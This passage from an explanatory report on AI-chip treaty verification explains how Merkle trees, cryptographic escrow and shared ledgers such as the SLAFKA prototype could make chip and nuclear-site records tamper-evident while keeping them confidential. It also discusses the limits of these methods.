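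A government could use customer records for domestic surveillance, such as finding out which researchers, newspapers or political groups were renting computing power. One safeguard is to list each customer under a number and encrypt the name with a separate key, held by a court or privacy regulator. Officials could still add up each customer's chip-hours but would have to justify any request for the name. The key could also be split among five office-holders so that it would take any three of them to use it.

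Two authorities could compare confidential lists using confidential computing, a feature of recent chips. Both would review the program in advance, and it would show them only the result, such as the number of identifiers that didn't match. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that this confidentiality probably wouldn't withstand all the methods available to a state.

The body that runs the ledger could also abuse its position. If it has to approve every sale, it can delay one company's purchases and speed up another's. An official could delete a company's chips from the records and then accuse the company of hiding them. Independent auditors should be able to see every search, change and refusal, and companies should be able to appeal. The auditors would also need proof that nobody had rewritten the records before the audit.

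### Fixing a record without publishing it

A hash, the kind of code that can fingerprint a model's weights, can also show whether a ledger has been altered. It is typically 256 or 512 bits long, whatever the length of the record, and finding a second record with the same hash is practically impossible. If an authority publishes the hash of its ledger today, it can't later pass off an altered version as the original.

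With a single hash of the whole ledger, however, an auditor would need to see everything to check one entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a ledger of four chips, the calculation is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash each entry | A = hash(chip 1), B = hash(chip 2), C = hash(chip 3), D = hash(chip 4) |
| Hash each pair | E = hash(A, B), F = hash(C, D) |
| Hash the two results | Root = hash(E, F) |

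The authority publishes only the root. To prove later that chip 4 was in the ledger, it gives the auditor the entry for chip 4 and the codes C and E. The auditor hashes the entry to get D, combines C and D to get F, and combines E and F. If the result equals the published root, chip 4 was in the ledger when the authority published it. The auditor hasn't seen the entries for the other three chips.

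Doubling the size of the ledger adds only one more code to each proof. For a ledger of 20 million chips, the authority would have to supply about 25 codes per proof. At 256 bits each, these take up 800 bytes, less than a short email.

Each entry should also contain a long random number to make it impractical to guess the chip's identifier from the entry's hash. Without it, someone who knew the chip's production lot, which has 25 wafers with 60 dies each, could hash all 1,500 possible ECIDs almost instantly and see which one matched.

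### The proposal for TSMC

Cankaya wants TSMC to put its ECID records into a Merkle tree and publish a new root whenever it adds a batch. TSMC wouldn't have to disclose any identifiers or the batch's size. Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, uses the same method and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. The method therefore works at the scale of the chip industry, and its cost to TSMC would be negligible.

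Cankaya worries mainly about an insider deleting the records of smuggled chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about its 2-nanometre process. Cankaya argues that someone with similar access might alter production records. He wants TSMC to act before any treaty dispute begins, because rivals would find it harder to dismiss a root that predates the dispute as the product of political pressure.

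A basic Merkle tree can prove that a chip is in the record but can't easily prove that a chip is absent. If inspectors found a suspicious chip, TSMC might have to open the entire record to show that the chip wasn't there. If the entries were sorted by identifier, TSMC could reveal only the two neighbouring entries that the chip would have appeared between.

### An escrow for nuclear sites

A similar structure can help a government that is afraid to reveal everything at once. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored the idea for warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) developed a version for North Korea. The United States has wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites early in negotiations, but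 North Korea has reason to fear that the list would help the United States attack if the talks failed.

Under their scheme, North Korea would first prepare the full list and hand over only the root of its Merkle tree. The tree covers a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, with an entry for every point whether or not there is a site there. North Korea would probably have 100 to 200 sites to declare. It would open one entry at a time, before inspectors visited. Each entry has layers, so the first could give the type of facility while the numbers of warheads and missiles stay hidden until later.

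The empty entries let inspectors test completeness. If American intelligence suspects an undeclared site, the United States can give its coordinates and ask North Korea to open that entry. If the site is listed, inspectors can visit it later. An empty entry commits North Korea to the claim that nothing is there, which inspectors would have to check through a special inspection.

The order of inspections matters too. Suppose 10 of 150 listed sites have false entries. By the sampling rule for servers, inspectors who opened 38 entries at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with sites already known. It could then leave the false entries until last.

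On the first day of a chip treaty, a country could make the same kind of commitment to its data centres, including military ones, and reveal them gradually. This would ease the fear of a target list only temporarily, because inspectors would eventually need every address. Gradual disclosure would also be too slow for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who expect authorities to find the largest clusters on the first day.

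The escrow is a mathematical design, and the paper reports no trial with a government. Its security could also weaken over time. Researchers have already found two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

Chip stocks change constantly, so a ledger would need new commitments at regular intervals. Philippe and colleagues propose that each commitment include a hash of the previous one, which would prevent a government from secretly changing its record of an earlier period. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) extends this idea by turning treaty limits into cryptographic rules and letting each side challenge the other's past commitments.

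### SLAFKA and shared copies

A blockchain links successive blocks of records in the same way, and a distributed ledger gives several participants their own copies. In March 2020, STUK, the Stimson Center and the University of New South Wales launched SLAFKA, a prototype that applied this to accounts of nuclear material. According to the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial*, the prototype imitates Finland's national system with three fictional operators and three fictional regulators.

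When an operator enters a shipment, the software checks it against agreed rules, and designated participants must endorse it before the copies of the ledger change. Each facility sees only the material it holds or that is in transit to it, while the regulator sees every transaction, according to the Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA*. A participant who can't read an encrypted entry can still check that nobody has altered it.

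SLAFKA showed in working software that a shared record can be compatible with strict confidentiality. Because its participants were fictional, it couldn't show whether rival governments would agree on who may endorse entries, or whether busy staff would enter them correctly. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) worked directly on the matching problem in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, building a demonstration at an American national laboratory.

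A chip ledger may not need a blockchain. If everyone accepts one authority, an ordinary database with regularly published Merkle roots would make tampering just as visible and would be simpler to run. The Stimson Center notes that the two kinds of system can do many of the same things. Shared copies are more useful when the parties can't agree on a single holder. If the United States and China each had a copy, neither could erase the history by withdrawing from the treaty, but spies would have two copies to attack.

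### A permanent record can still be false

Hashes and shared copies protect an entry only after somebody has made it. If a factory leaves 1,000 chips out of its records, the Merkle root preserves the omission. If a company scans the label on an empty box, every copy of a distributed ledger will show the same non-existent chip. The participants who endorse a transaction can check it against rules and earlier entries, but not against the physical chips.

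Cankaya considers the scenario of a false original record at TSMC rather contrived, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and then keep the staff quiet. This argument is fairly persuasive for chips made years ago but less so for future production, especially at a factory whose own government wants to hide chips from a treaty.

A commitment forces a liar to choose a story before knowing what evidence will appear. A government that has committed to a list of 150 sites can't add another after a satellite photographs it. Similarly, if an inspector finds a chip whose ECID is missing from the factory's committed record, the factory can't insert the entry afterwards and claim it was there all along.
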